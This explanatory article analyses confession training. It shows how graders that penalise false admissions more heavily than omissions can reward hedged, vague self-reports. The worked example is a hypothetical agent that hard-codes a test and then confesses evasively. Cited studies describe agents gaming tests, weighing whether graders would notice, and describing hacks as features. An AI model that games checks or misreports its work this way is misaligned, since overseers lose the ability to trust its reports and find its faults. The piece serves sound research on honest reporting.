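# How asymmetric penalties can make hedged confessions the reward-maximizing strategy

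## What a confession is and what makes one hedged

In language model training, a confession is a report that a model gives after its main answer, describing where that answer fell short of the model's instructions or policies. Developers want these reports because a model can cut corners and still produce a result that looks right. A second model or program, called the grader, reads the confession and assigns it a reward, and training makes the kinds of confession that earn higher rewards more common.

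A model's confession can contain a false admission, where the model admits to something it did not do, or an omission, where it leaves out a fault or a detail of one. A designer may decide that false admissions are worse, since each one sends somebody looking for a fault that is not there. A grader that follows this view penalizes a false admission more than an omission of equal importance. This asymmetric penalty can favour the hedged confession, an admission worded so loosely or tentatively that almost no finding could show it to be false. For example, "I may have taken some shortcuts" is consistent with nearly anything an inspector might find in the work, so it gives the inspector little help.

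### How reward changes what a model writes

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores rather than from examples to copy. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. A grader scores each response. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that responses with above-average scores become a little more probable and those with below-average scores a little less. After many thousands of these steps, the model mostly writes the kinds of response that scored well.

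A toy case with only two wordings shows what drives the change. Suppose that a model hedges in a share *p* of its confessions and is specific in the rest, and let *H* and *S* be the average rewards for hedged and specific confessions. One step of the simplest algorithm, a policy gradient, moves the log-odds of hedging by an amount proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *S*).

If hedging earns more on average, the expression is positive and hedging becomes more common, however small the gap. With a gap of 0.1, the push is 0.00475 when the model hedges 5% of the time and 0.025, about five times as strong, when it hedges half the time, so a rare habit can spread slowly at first and then quickly. At *p* = 0 there is no push, because training cannot reinforce a wording that the model never tries. This offers little protection here, because language models learn from human writing and people often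 hedge.

The expression has no term for a plan. The model writes "may have" in some confessions because people write that way, the grader deducts less from those confessions, and training shifts the weights toward hedging. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner makes the more general claim that reward builds habits of computation into a network, and that the trained network will not come to value reward for its own sake. The spread of hedging does not depend on this claim, because the change in the log-odds is the same whether or not the model values reward.

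A designer cannot rule out deliberate hedging, because models sometimes consider whether they will be caught. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents small tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, and counted 467 episodes in which an agent cheated to pass that test. In 163 of them (35%), the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. But training with a grader that rewards hedging will produce it even in a model that never considers whether anyone will notice.

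### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which the company tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user as usual. It then receives a system message, an instruction separate from the user's request, to write a confession about that answer. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether it lists all the objectives, analyzes compliance accurately, and covers the uncertainties.

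The model receives separate rewards for its main answer and its confession. The first depends on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety, while the second depends only on honesty. If the model cheats on a coding task and fools the task grader, it keeps the task reward and can also earn the confession reward by admitting the cheat. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where callers report themselves and keep the proceeds of their wrongdoing.

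The separation removes one reason for concealment, since an admission does not lower the reward for the main task. It leaves open how the confession reward treats a precise admission compared with a vague one, so the model may still have a reason to hedge. The reward is meant to depend on "honesty alone", but in practice it depends on what the grader can detect. OpenAI gave its grader no ground-truth labels, meaning no outside record of whether the model had complied. The grader also did not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In reply to a reader's question, Barak and colleagues explained that the chain of thought had not helped much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if chains of thought became harder to read.

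A confession in this format has two parts. The first lists the objectives, meaning every stated or implied instruction or constraint that the answer should have met. Each objective has a verdict on compliance and a reason for it. The second lists uncertainties and conflicts, such as ambiguous instructions, safety issues and judgement calls.

In OpenAI's published example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of approximately those lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, which worked on a weak grader. In its confession, it marked the objective about the letter's content as met and quoted phrases in support. It marked the word counts as not met, saying that the first sentence "does not appear to have 12 words". The verdict is plain, but the reason is more hedged than necessary, because an actual count would have settled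 the matter. OpenAI printed the confession in paraphrase and with cuts, so the original may have included one.

### One hard-coded test and four confessions

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, for a function that computes postage from a parcel's weight and a table of rates. The user supplies five tests, and the agent's function passes four. In test 5, the correct price for a 12-kilogram parcel is 41.50, but the function returns 38.00 because the agent has misread the rates for parcels above 10 kilograms. The agent adds a line of code instead of looking for the mistake. The new line, line 14, returns 41.50 whenever the weight is exactly 12. All five tests now pass, but the function still returns the wrong price for an 11-kilogram parcel. Programmers call this hard-coding the expected output.

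Real agents do much the same, at rates that vary widely with the task. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents on competition problems, found only two cases, both from GPT-5.5 on a single problem. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, but one visible test contradicted it, so the model added an exact-match guard for that test. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, where no correct solution could pass every test, Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote its solution to fit the bad test in all 120 of its episodes, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

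The postage agent could write any of these four confessions.

| Confession | Text | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific and true | "I did not meet the objective of pricing every parcel by the table of rates. Line 14 returns 41.50 whenever the weight is 12, so that test 5 passes. Other parcels above 10 kilograms still get the wrong price." | Line 14 is there and works as described. |
| Specific and wrong | "I did not meet the objective of leaving the tests alone. I changed test 5 so that it expects 38.00." | The test file is unchanged. |
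| Hedged | Under uncertainties: "The solution may rely on some shortcuts in its handling of certain cases." | Almost nothing in the code could contradict it. |
| Silent | "Objective: pass the five tests. Result: fully complied." | The tests do pass. Line 14 goes unmentioned. |

The specific but wrong confession is a false admission, even though something did go wrong with test 5. The silent confession contains no false sentence, but Ozer and Nti, who encountered many reports like it, locate the deception in what the reports leave out. If the model had listed the table of rates as an objective and marked it as met, the confession would have been a denial, which a grader could refute by pricing an 11-kilogram parcel.

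### Three kinds of vagueness

The hedged confession in the table uses doubtful wording, gives little detail, and mentions what the model did without saying it was wrong. Each of these can occur alone, so a grader that discourages one may not discourage the others. Each also resembles an honest statement from a model that does not know what it did or whether it was wrong.

A model can hedge even a specific confession by adding "may" or "possibly" to a claim that could turn out false. "I may have hard-coded test 5" names the act and the test, and only the "may" keeps the statement from being wrong if the grader finds nothing. The same sentence is honest when the model cannot tell whether it hard-coded the test, for instance because another agent wrote part of the file or because the early part of a long session is no longer in its context.

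Eikema and colleagues, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), call hedging faithful when the wording fits what the model believes. Their training method matches a model's hedges to the spread of its own answers. By that standard, a model that replies "yes, I hard-coded test 5" almost every time someone asks, but writes "may have" in its confession, is hedging unfaithfully. Without such training, models mostly overstate their confidence instead. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. The presence or absence of "may" in a confession is therefore not good evidence of what the model believes.

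A coarse description leaves out detail without sounding any less confident. "I took some shortcuts with the tests" is a flat assertion that would be equally true of an agent that had deleted a test, skipped two, or hard-coded all five. Graders may favour this kind of sentence even before a penalty is set. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that preference models, which predict which of two responses people would choose, tend to favour broad statements over concrete ones. It conjectures that one possible cause is that vague statements are less falsifiable and so drew fewer penalties in the training data. An asymmetric penalty would create the same mechanism on purpose.

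A model can honestly lack the detail. After a long session, it may remember that it hard-coded the output of one test but not which test. It can then say what it doesn't know, as in "I hard-coded the output of one test in this file and cannot now tell which one." A reader could disprove that sentence by checking the file, whereas "some shortcuts" gives the reader nothing specific to look for. A follow-up question also helps distinguish honest ignorance from hedging. If the model answers "test 5, line 14" without reopening the file, it had the detail when it wrote the confession.

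Mentioning a fact without admitting that it was a fault is harder to spot, because the sentence can be both precise and correct. Any check of the code would confirm the sentence "Line 14 includes a compatibility value for 12-kilogram parcels", and most readers would take the value for a feature, because the model never admits that it is a fault. The example is adapted from a real report. In a temperature-conversion task, Ozer and Nti recorded GPT-5.6 Sol reporting a "compatibility value" for 100°C after the model had considered in its reasoning whether the grader would catch a special case. Two judge models read all 467 cheating episodes. Both found at least partial disclosure in 259 reports, but a clear explanation of the conflict in only 142.

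*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports a similar count. In 291 of 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. Neither study rewarded its agents for honest confessions, so the counts show how often agents write this way unprompted but not how confession training would affect it.

A hedged confession can resemble an honest statement of doubt about the rule. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, no agent cheated in 280 further episodes, so the original instructions really had been unclear. An agent given those original instructions can honestly write that the test contradicts the specification, that nobody said which comes first, and that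 it followed the test. Kimi K3 explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes. The phrase "compatibility value" conveys none of this, although the agents had recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of all cheating episodes.

The confession format includes a list of uncertainties and conflicts, where a model can properly express doubt. Barak and colleagues count this among the format's advantages because a model that doesn't know whether to refuse or comply in a hard case under a safety policy can always report that the question arose. A model can also use this list to hedge without marking any objective as failed.

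For their evaluations, Barak and colleagues had a judge model sort confessions into five groups. Confessions in the best group name an objective and explain that the bad behaviour made the model fail it. The other four groups are for confessions that mention the behaviour without tying it to a failed objective, express uncertainty about whether it occurred, leave it out, or deny it. These groups separate out confessions that admit the fact but not the fault, and those with doubtful wording, but not those that describe the behaviour coarsely. A confession that marks the table of rates as not met because of "some shortcuts" could be placed in the best group alongside one that cites line 14.

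### What a model can be expected to know

A model that says it is unsure why it hard-coded a test deserves more benefit of the doubt than one that says it is unsure whether it did. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model has the same weights as when it did the task and can draw on all the reasoning it produced along the way. The postage agent wrote line 14 a few minutes ago and can still read it, so its "may have" is hard to believe. In discussion with readers, Barak and colleagues also agreed that confessions are for now better at eliciting what a model did than why, and that finding the reason generally takes an experiment, such as rerunning the same prompt without the suspected motive in it.

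A grader can seldom tell from a confession alone whether the model is actually uncertain. A model that no longer has a record of its work might write "I may have hard-coded test 5", but so might a model that can still see the hard-coded result on line 14. A grader that sees only the sentence must give both the same reward.

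## How to calculate whether a grader favours a hedged confession

Before training, a designer can use four numbers to calculate whether hedged or specific confessions will earn more on average. Let *g* be the reward for a specific admission that the grader accepts as correct, and *c* the amount it deducts for one that it rejects. Let *p* be the chance that it accepts a specific admission. (In the policy-gradient example above, *p* was the share of hedged confessions.) Let *v* be the reward for a hedged confession, which is certain because the confession gives the grader nothing to reject.

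### The break-even for a whole admission

If the postage agent names line 14, it earns *g* with probability *p* and loses *c* otherwise, an average of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If it writes "some shortcuts", it earns *v*. Naming the line pays better when *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *v*. Adding *c* to both sides and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*v* + *c*)/(*g* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Rewards range from −*c* to *g*, a span of *g* + *c*, and the hedged confession's reward is *v* + *c* above the bottom, so the break-even probability is the fraction of the range that lies below the hedge. A heavier penalty extends the range downwards while *v* stays the same. This puts the hedge relatively closer to the top, so a specific admission needs a better chance of acceptance to beat it. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive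 number, doesn't change the break-even probability.

Suppose an accepted admission earns 1, a hedged one earns 0.6, and the grader would accept the agent's admission about line 14 with probability 0.85.

| Penalty *c* | Break-even probability | Average for the specific admission at *p* = 0.85 | Reward for hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

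The agent does better by naming the line at the two lower penalties and by hedging at the highest. Hedging becomes the better strategy once *c* exceeds (*pg* − *v*)/(1 − *p*), which is about 1.67 here. This threshold rises steeply with *p*, from 0.33 for an admission that the grader accepts 70% of the time to 7 for one that it accepts 95% of the time. The same penalty can therefore be harmless for faults that are easy to confirm and still teach the model to hedge about faults that are a little harder to confirm.

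The same calculation appears in work on when a model should decline to answer a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Putting *g* = 1, *v* = 0 and that penalty into the formula gives a break-even of *t*. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.) *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan et al., 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for "I don't know". Raising that reward from 0 to 0.3 moves the break-even from 0.5 to 0.65.

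Kalai and colleagues mention hedging and omitting details as other ways to signal uncertainty, so the idea extends easily to confessions. In practice, though, a grader can recognise "I don't know" and give it whatever reward the designer chose. A hedged confession looks like a confession, so the grader may give it much of the credit for one even though nobody decided that it should.

Credit for vagueness has the same effect as a penalty for errors. A grader that gives 0.5 for a vague answer and deducts nothing for errors has a break-even of 0.5, and so does a grader that gives nothing for a vague answer and deducts 1 for errors. With neither credit nor penalty, the break-even is 0 and any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models tuned to ordinary right-or-wrong tests confidently make things up.

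The formula gives the best choice for a model that knows its chances, but a trained model may not learn to make that choice. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small language model on logic puzzles, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a different deduction for errors in each copy. The copy with no deduction almost never abstained. Copies with deductions between 1 and 5 abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, roughly as one would expect. At a deduction of 20, where the break-even is 0.95, the model abstained on everything. This was more cautious than the reward justified, because the copy trained with a deduction of 10 would have averaged 0.559 with a deduction of 20, while abstaining on everything earns 0. A likely reason is that the model's answers were still too unreliable early in training, so it learned to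 abstain before they improved, and then there were no answers left to reinforce. Specific admissions under a very heavy penalty probably carry the same risk, so the break-even is a better guide to the direction in which a penalty will shift a model's behaviour than to the size of the shift.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried stating the penalty in the prompt, without any training. The 11 frontier models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the stated penalty was 100. So asking a model how it would confess under a given penalty is a poor substitute for calculating what training under that penalty would reward.

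### Hedging without an asymmetric penalty, and the reverse

Hedging can have the higher expected reward even without an asymmetric penalty. If *v* = *g*, the break-even is 1 whatever the penalty, so hedging is better at any *p* below 1, even when *c* = 0.

A grader that starts from full marks and deducts for each error will give full marks to "The solution may rely on some shortcuts", because the sentence contains no error. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write image captions, includes a safeguard against the same problem. A judge model lists the differences between the new caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and deducts for errors. If it lists no differences, the caption receives a neutral reward, because full marks would favour short or non-committal captions.

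An asymmetric penalty is also not sufficient to favour hedging. A model that is certain of acceptance earns *g* by being specific and *v* by hedging, so being specific earns it *g* − *v* more, however large the penalty is. In the table's example with *c* = 3, a specific admission with a 99% chance of acceptance earns 0.96 on average, well above the 0.6 for hedging. The result also depends on *v*. At *p* = 0.85 and *c* = 3, the specific admission earns 0.40, so it would be the better choice if the grader gave hedged confessions less than that. Requiring evidence can both lower *v* and raise *p*, as a later section explains.

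Whenever *v* is below *g*, a heavier penalty raises the break-even chance of acceptance. Hedging then has the higher expected reward for every admission whose chance of acceptance is below the new break-even, but there may be hardly any such admissions if the grader rejects few true ones.

The argument for confession training leaves out hedging. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the confession reward, because a model that cheated can show how it did so, while a denial has to fool the grader. In their example, a lie fools the grader half the time, so honesty wins if the grader confirms a true confession more than half the time. If both statements earn *g* when they succeed and lose *c* when they fail, the size of the penalty doesn't affect this comparison, but it matters once the model can also hedge. Suppose that *g* is 1, a true and specific confession succeeds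 70% of the time, a lie succeeds 50% of the time, and a hedge always earns 0.6. With no penalty, honesty averages 0.7, hedging 0.6 and lying 0.5. With a penalty of 1, honesty falls to 0.4 and lying to 0, so honesty still beats lying, but hedging now earns the most at 0.6.

### Single details and unnoticed omissions

Most confessions are partly specific and partly vague. The postage agent might admit to hard-coding a test and either mention or omit that parcels of other weights still get the wrong price. The calculation for a single detail needs to include the reward lost by leaving it out.

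Let *b* be a bonus for a correct detail, *c* the penalty for a wrong one, *m* the penalty for an omission, and *d* the chance that the grader notices the omission. Let *p* now be the chance that the detail is correct, and suppose for the moment that the grader judges every stated detail properly. Stating the detail earns *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Leaving it out costs *m* only if the detail was correct and the grader notices that it is missing, so the average is −*pdm*. Stating it pays better when

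*p* > *c*/(*c* + *b* + *dm*).

With no bonus and equal penalties of 1, the break-even is 0.5 if the grader detects every omission. If it detects one in ten, the break-even is 1/1.1, or 0.91, because the average penalty for an omission falls to 0.1 while the penalty for a false detail stays at 1. A grader is asymmetric in effect, with a break-even above 0.5, whenever *c* is greater than *b* + *dm*. If it never detects omissions and gives no bonus, the break-even is 1 for any penalty above zero, and the model should leave out every detail it is not certain of.

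The available measurements are not much better than one in ten. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested the language models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. They started with notes they had repaired and checked against the transcripts, then removed one known fact from some and added or altered one in others, giving 500 pairs of flawed and clean notes. They measured the share of pairs in which a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Across eight judge designs, this share was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. The judges had the transcript, so they had all the information they needed to spot the omissions.

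Models also have trouble judging omissions in other kinds of text and in image captions. Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that language models are poor at identifying what has been deleted from a document, especially when little is missing. In a confession, the omission may be a single clause. Performance improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap, but a grader cannot insert one without already knowing what the model left out. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, two judge models agreed less about how many facts a caption was missing (a rank correlation of 0.33) than about how many false claims it contained (0.54). A judge also found 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human-written reference, but 0.44 when it had only the image. OpenAI's confession grader has no record of what the model did wrong, so it is closer to the judge without a reference.

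Telling the grader to look harder for omissions also tends to produce more false alarms, so the formula needs to account for them. Suppose the grader complains of an omission with probability *f* even when the confession is complete. Including the detail then reduces the chance of a complaint only from *d* to *f*, and the break-even becomes *c*/(*c* + *b* + (*d* − *f*)*m*). The following table gives rates that Fox and colleagues measured on single notes, and its last column applies the formula to them with *b* = 0 and *c* = *m* = 1.

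| Judge | Flags a note with a missing fact | Flags a complete note | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only whether the note's content has support, eight yes/no votes | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.98 |
| Asked about completeness as well, eight yes/no votes | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.91 |
| Several calls: list the transcript's facts, then look for each in the note | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.82 |
| One call with the same procedure and room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.77 |

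Asking about completeness raised the detection rate more than fourfold but lowered the break-even only from 0.98 to 0.91. The judges that listed the facts first did better because they had specific items to look for, but they still missed most of the omissions. These judges were checking medical notes rather than confessions, and a grader that can run code may find a hard-coded test more easily than they found a missing allergy. Still, a designer who has not measured *d* and *f* has no reason to assume that equal penalties have the same effect.

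A designer could also raise *m* to compensate. For the judge with the 42.3% detection rate, *m* would have to be about 10 to bring the break-even down to 0.5. At that value, false alarms alone would lower a complete confession's average score by more than 3 points, several times what it could gain by being right.

Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of each type of mistake, omissions and factual errors. Equal penalties would remain roughly equal in effect with reviewers who miss both types about equally often.

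A vague mention might hide an omission better than silence. In the best of the eight designs, the judge ranked the pair correctly 69% of the time (counting ties as half) when Fox and colleagues had removed a fact completely, 61% when a fragment of it remained, and 53% when the note stated the fact again elsewhere. "Some shortcuts" is a fragment of the truth about line 14, and a grader that finds it may be less likely to detect what is missing. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in how often judges flagged complete and partial removals of the same fact was not statistically significant after Fox and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

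### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the grader

The agent's admission about line 14 might have an 85% chance of being accepted for either of two reasons. The agent may be only 85% sure that it hard-coded the test, with a grader that never makes mistakes. Or the agent may be certain, with a grader that wrongly rejects 15% of true admissions. Both cases give *p* = 0.85, but hedging is honest only when the agent is unsure.

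To separate them, let *k* be the model's confidence that its admission is true, *a* the share of true admissions that the grader accepts, and *e* the share of false ones that it accepts. Then

*p* = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*e*.

If the grader accepts 90% of true admissions and 10% of false ones, a model that is certain has *p* = 0.90, the maximum, and a model that is 90% confident has *p* = 0.82. If the break-even *p* is higher than *a*, even a model that knows what it did earns more by hedging. With *g* = 1 and *v* = 0.6, a grader that accepts 90% of true admissions must have a penalty below 3 to avoid this. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that three human experts agreed with 87% of its judge's labels for false and missing claims. If a confession grader accepted true admissions at that rate, the penalty would have to stay below about 2.1.

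How high *a* can be depends on the fault. In the experiment behind the letter with alternating sentence lengths, Barak and colleagues found that the weak judge became worse at detecting failures in the main answers during training. The confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%, even though the same judge graded them. Barak and colleagues believe this is because a failure is easy to verify once somebody points it out. *a* can therefore be high for faults like a wrong word count or a hard-coded test. An admission such as "I read the instruction more narrowly than the user probably meant" may be just as true, but a grader could reasonably disagree with it.

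There is less evidence about *k*. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to fail to confess honestly when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had broken it on purpose. We would expect this if confused models do not know they did anything wrong. The postage agent was confused about the rates but hard-coded line 14 deliberately, so it might be sure about the hard-coding and quite unsure why the price for 11 kilograms is wrong.

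When a model lacks knowledge, the designer should want it to hedge or, better, to say what it does not know. But when the model hedges because the grader is unreliable, training it to be more candid will not help while the reward still favours hedging. Reducing the penalty would help, as would making true admissions easier to confirm.

A break-even can also be too low. If the grader accepts many false admissions and penalizes the rest lightly, the model can gain reward by admitting to specific faults that it merely suspects. The designer wants a break-even that a well-informed model can clear but a guessing one cannot. With *a* = 0.90 and *e* = 0.10, a break-even of *p* = 0.80 requires the model to be at least 87.5% confident, which may be about right for a fault that takes an hour to check.

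### The model that did nothing wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the model has a fault to confess. In most runs it may have none, but it can still say "I may have cut corners", and the grader would find that just as hard to reject.

Suppose that the agent has misread nothing and priced every parcel correctly. If it reports full compliance, a grader that agrees gives it *g*, and a grader that wrongly suspects an omission deducts *m*. With false alarms at rate *f*, the average is (1 − *f*)*g* − *fm*. If the blanket hedge still earns *v*, it pays better than the truth when

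*f* > (*g* − *v*)/(*g* + *m*).

For *g* = *m* = 1 and *v* = 0.6, the limit is a false-alarm rate of 20%. The judge that flagged 32.1% of complete medical notes exceeds it. A grader with that rate would give an innocent model an average reward of 0.36 for truthfully stating that it complied and 0.6 for vaguely admitting guilt. Raising *m*, the penalty for omissions, lowers the limit, so a designer who does this to get faulty models to disclose their faults may also push innocent models to admit to faults they don't have.

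A hedge that a model attaches to every run is useless to the reader. If 5 runs in 100 contain a fault and all 100 confessions include the same hedge, the reader still has to inspect all 100 runs to find the 5. The confessions may look modest, and a check for false admissions might find none.

For this reason, Barak and colleagues apply a different standard to clean runs, where a good confession either denies the bad behaviour or does not mention it. In their tests, the model mostly met this standard even before confession training, and training made little difference. So models do not hedge on every run by default. Whether training with a particular grader would produce this habit depends on how much reward the grader gives a hedge on a clean run, which is easy to overlook when every test case contains a fault.

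### The matched-confession test

A designer can measure all of this on a real grader before using it in training. The test requires a set of runs with known faults and a corrected version of each. For the postage task, these would be the file with line 14 and a file in which the function reads the rates properly. The designer then writes the four confessions from the earlier table (specific and true, specific and wrong, hedged, silent), and the grader scores each against both versions. The confessions should be similar in length, layout and tone, so that the grader responds to their content.

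The following averages are for an invented grader. It gives 1 for a confession it accepts, −1 for one it rejects, and 0.6 for a hedge. It accepts 90% of true admissions and 10% of false ones. When a confession doesn't mention a fault, the grader flags one as missing 30% of the time if the file is faulty and 10% of the time if the file has been corrected.

| Confession | Faulty file | Corrected file |
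|---|---|---|
| "Line 14 returns 41.50 whenever the weight is 12" | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| "I changed test 5 so that it expects 38.00" | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| "The solution may rely on some shortcuts" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Fully complied" | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Let *T* be the average score for a specific admission that is true, *W* the average for one that is false, and *V* the average for a hedge. A model with confidence *k* in its admission expects *kT* + (1 − *k*)*W*, so being specific pays when

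*k* > (*V* − *W*)/(*T* − *W*).

This is the earlier break-even calculated with measured averages, and here it comes to 1.4/1.6, or 0.875. Because *T* and *W* already include the grader's mistakes, the result is the confidence that the model itself needs. The calculation also works for a grader that gives marks from 0 to 10 and never accepts or rejects anything. If *V* is higher than *T*, the grader scores a hedge above the exact truth and is unsuitable for that reason alone.

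With the scores for silence, we can also work out which response earns the most when a model is unsure whether line 14 is there at all. "Fully complied" earns more than hedging if the model thinks the fault is less than 50% likely. Between 50% and 87.5%, hedging earns the most, and above that, naming the line does. If the designer raises the penalty for a false admission from 1 to 3 and changes nothing else, *T* falls to 0.60 and *W* to −2.60. Hedging then earns the most at any confidence between 50% and 100%, and at 100% it ties with naming the line.

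For single details, the designer can compare confessions that differ in one clause. Let *x* be the amount that a true detail adds to the score and *y* the amount that a false one subtracts. Stating the detail raises the expected score when the model's confidence in it exceeds *y*/(*x* + *y*). If the true clause about other parcels above 10 kilograms adds 0.1 and a false clause in its place subtracts 1, the break-even confidence is about 0.91, regardless of the written rules on omissions. A bonus for correct details would increase *x*, and a later section discusses how large it should be.

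Several precautions make the results more reliable:

- **Checking the answer key.** Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes written by clinicians and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. When they tried to remove a fact completely from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification, often because the fact was still there in another form. A faulty run may likewise contain a second fault that nobody planted, and a confession that the designer has labelled as wrong may turn out to be true.
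- **Trying more than one kind of hedge.** Doubtful wording, coarse description and a fact stated without its fault may each earn a different score. The designer should use the highest of them as *V*, because training will favour whichever pays best.
- **Keeping the grader as it will be in training.** This includes its prompt and the amount of reasoning it may do. One of the prompts that Fox and colleagues tested ranked 55% of omission pairs correctly without room to reason and 67% with it.
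- **Separating types of fault.** With *c* = 1, a grader that accepts 98% of true admissions about hard-coded tests and 70% of those about misread instructions gives averages of 0.96 and 0.40. Against a hedge worth 0.6, it rewards precision about tests and vagueness about instructions. An overall average would conceal this.
- **Using enough runs.** With a reward of 1, a penalty of 3 and 90% acceptance, individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.12. Scores for the same run tend to resemble each other, so the number of separate runs matters more than the number of scores.
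- **Holding some runs back.** If the designer adjusts the grader's prompt in response to the test, the final measurement should come from runs that played no part in the adjustment. An automated search by Fox and colleagues produced a prompt that gained 5.2 points on the notes used to select it. On new notes, it did 2.3 points worse than the original.

The designer then needs to compare the break-even confidence with how often the model's specific admissions are true. The designer can measure this for each type of fault by checking a sample of admissions from runs with known outcomes. If the break-even is 0.875 and 95% of the model's specific admissions about hard-coded tests are true, the grader favours being specific about that fault. If only 80% are true, hedging scores better on average, although the model may still do well by being specific when it has good reason to be sure.

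These figures will change during training as the model learns to do the task differently and produces hedges that the test did not include. The designer should therefore repeat the test periodically with hedged confessions from the model's recent output, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

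## Whether confession training has made models vaguer or more specific

OpenAI's published results suggest that confession training made one kind of hedging less common. After training, models that had misbehaved were less likely to say they were unsure whether they had, and more likely to admit it and name the objective they had failed. There is much less evidence about whether training made models describe their faults less vaguely, because most of the evaluations count a fault as confessed however little detail the confession gives. The results also don't show the effect of an asymmetric penalty, because OpenAI has not described its grader as having one or published a comparison of graders with different penalties.

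### What OpenAI's grader penalizes

Under OpenAI's three criteria, a confession can lose marks for leaving out an objective, giving a wrong verdict on one, or leaving out an uncertainty. The penalty for wrong verdicts covers false admissions as well as false claims of compliance. OpenAI has not published the weight of each criterion. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, describes both missing and false items as things that "can be thought of as lies". Neither OpenAI's description nor the summary suggests that a false admission is penalized more heavily than an omission.

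However, Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, later told a reader in a comment that the team was shaping the reward to heavily penalize leaving out any tampering or judgement call. He was describing work in progress, so the penalty may not have affected the published results. Its effect also depends on how often the grader notices an omission, as the earlier formula for single details showed.

The grader could still give hedging too much credit. Suppose the postage agent lists the table of rates as an objective, marks it as not met, and gives "some shortcuts" as the reason. The list of objectives is complete and the verdict is correct. A vague line under uncertainties would satisfy the last criterion, so the agent could score well on all three without mentioning line 14. OpenAI says it rewards an "evidence-backed explanation", so its grader may well deduct something for the missing detail,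 but a new grader prompted with only the three criteria may not.

The grader also seems to reward long confessions. Gabriel Wu, another of the researchers, reported that longer confessions tended to score higher, though this was only a correlation, and that the model learned to be very verbose. Rewarding length would discourage one-line hedges, but a model could also make a confession long by listing many things that may have gone wrong.

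### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues argue that a model has less reason to fool the confession grader than the task grader, not that the confession grader is hard to fool. In their example, a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader. Cheating therefore has the higher expected reward on the task, while an honest confession is easy to write.

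An honest confession is also easier to check than the work itself. A grader looking for faults in the postage function has to consider every rate and weight, but one that has read "line 14 returns 41.50 whenever the weight is 12" only has to look at line 14. Barak and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest for flagrant and deliberate cheating, where the model has the best evidence to offer.

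The argument still requires the grader to confirm true confessions more often than it accepts lies. The earlier calculation showed that even this is not enough to make honesty earn more reward than hedging.

OpenAI's experiment on sentence word counts, described earlier, tests this argument because the same weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. According to Wu, the judge correctly graded about half of the non-compliant answers at the start of training. That share fell as the model learned the trick with the bracketed numbers, while the share of non-compliant answers the model confessed to rose to nearly 100%.

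The model's verdicts were also mostly right when an answer complied, so it was not confessing every time. Its confessions were right more often than the judge's verdicts on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a weak grader can reward honest confessions even while rewarding dishonest answers.

It is weaker evidence that confession training caused the improvement, because OpenAI did not run the same training without the confession reward. Barak expected that without that reward, confessions would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Sam Marks, who leads a group at Anthropic that has also trained models to report on themselves, thought they might have improved anyway. His impression from unpublished experiments on a similar coding task was that models become no more likely to conceal a trick as they learn to use it.

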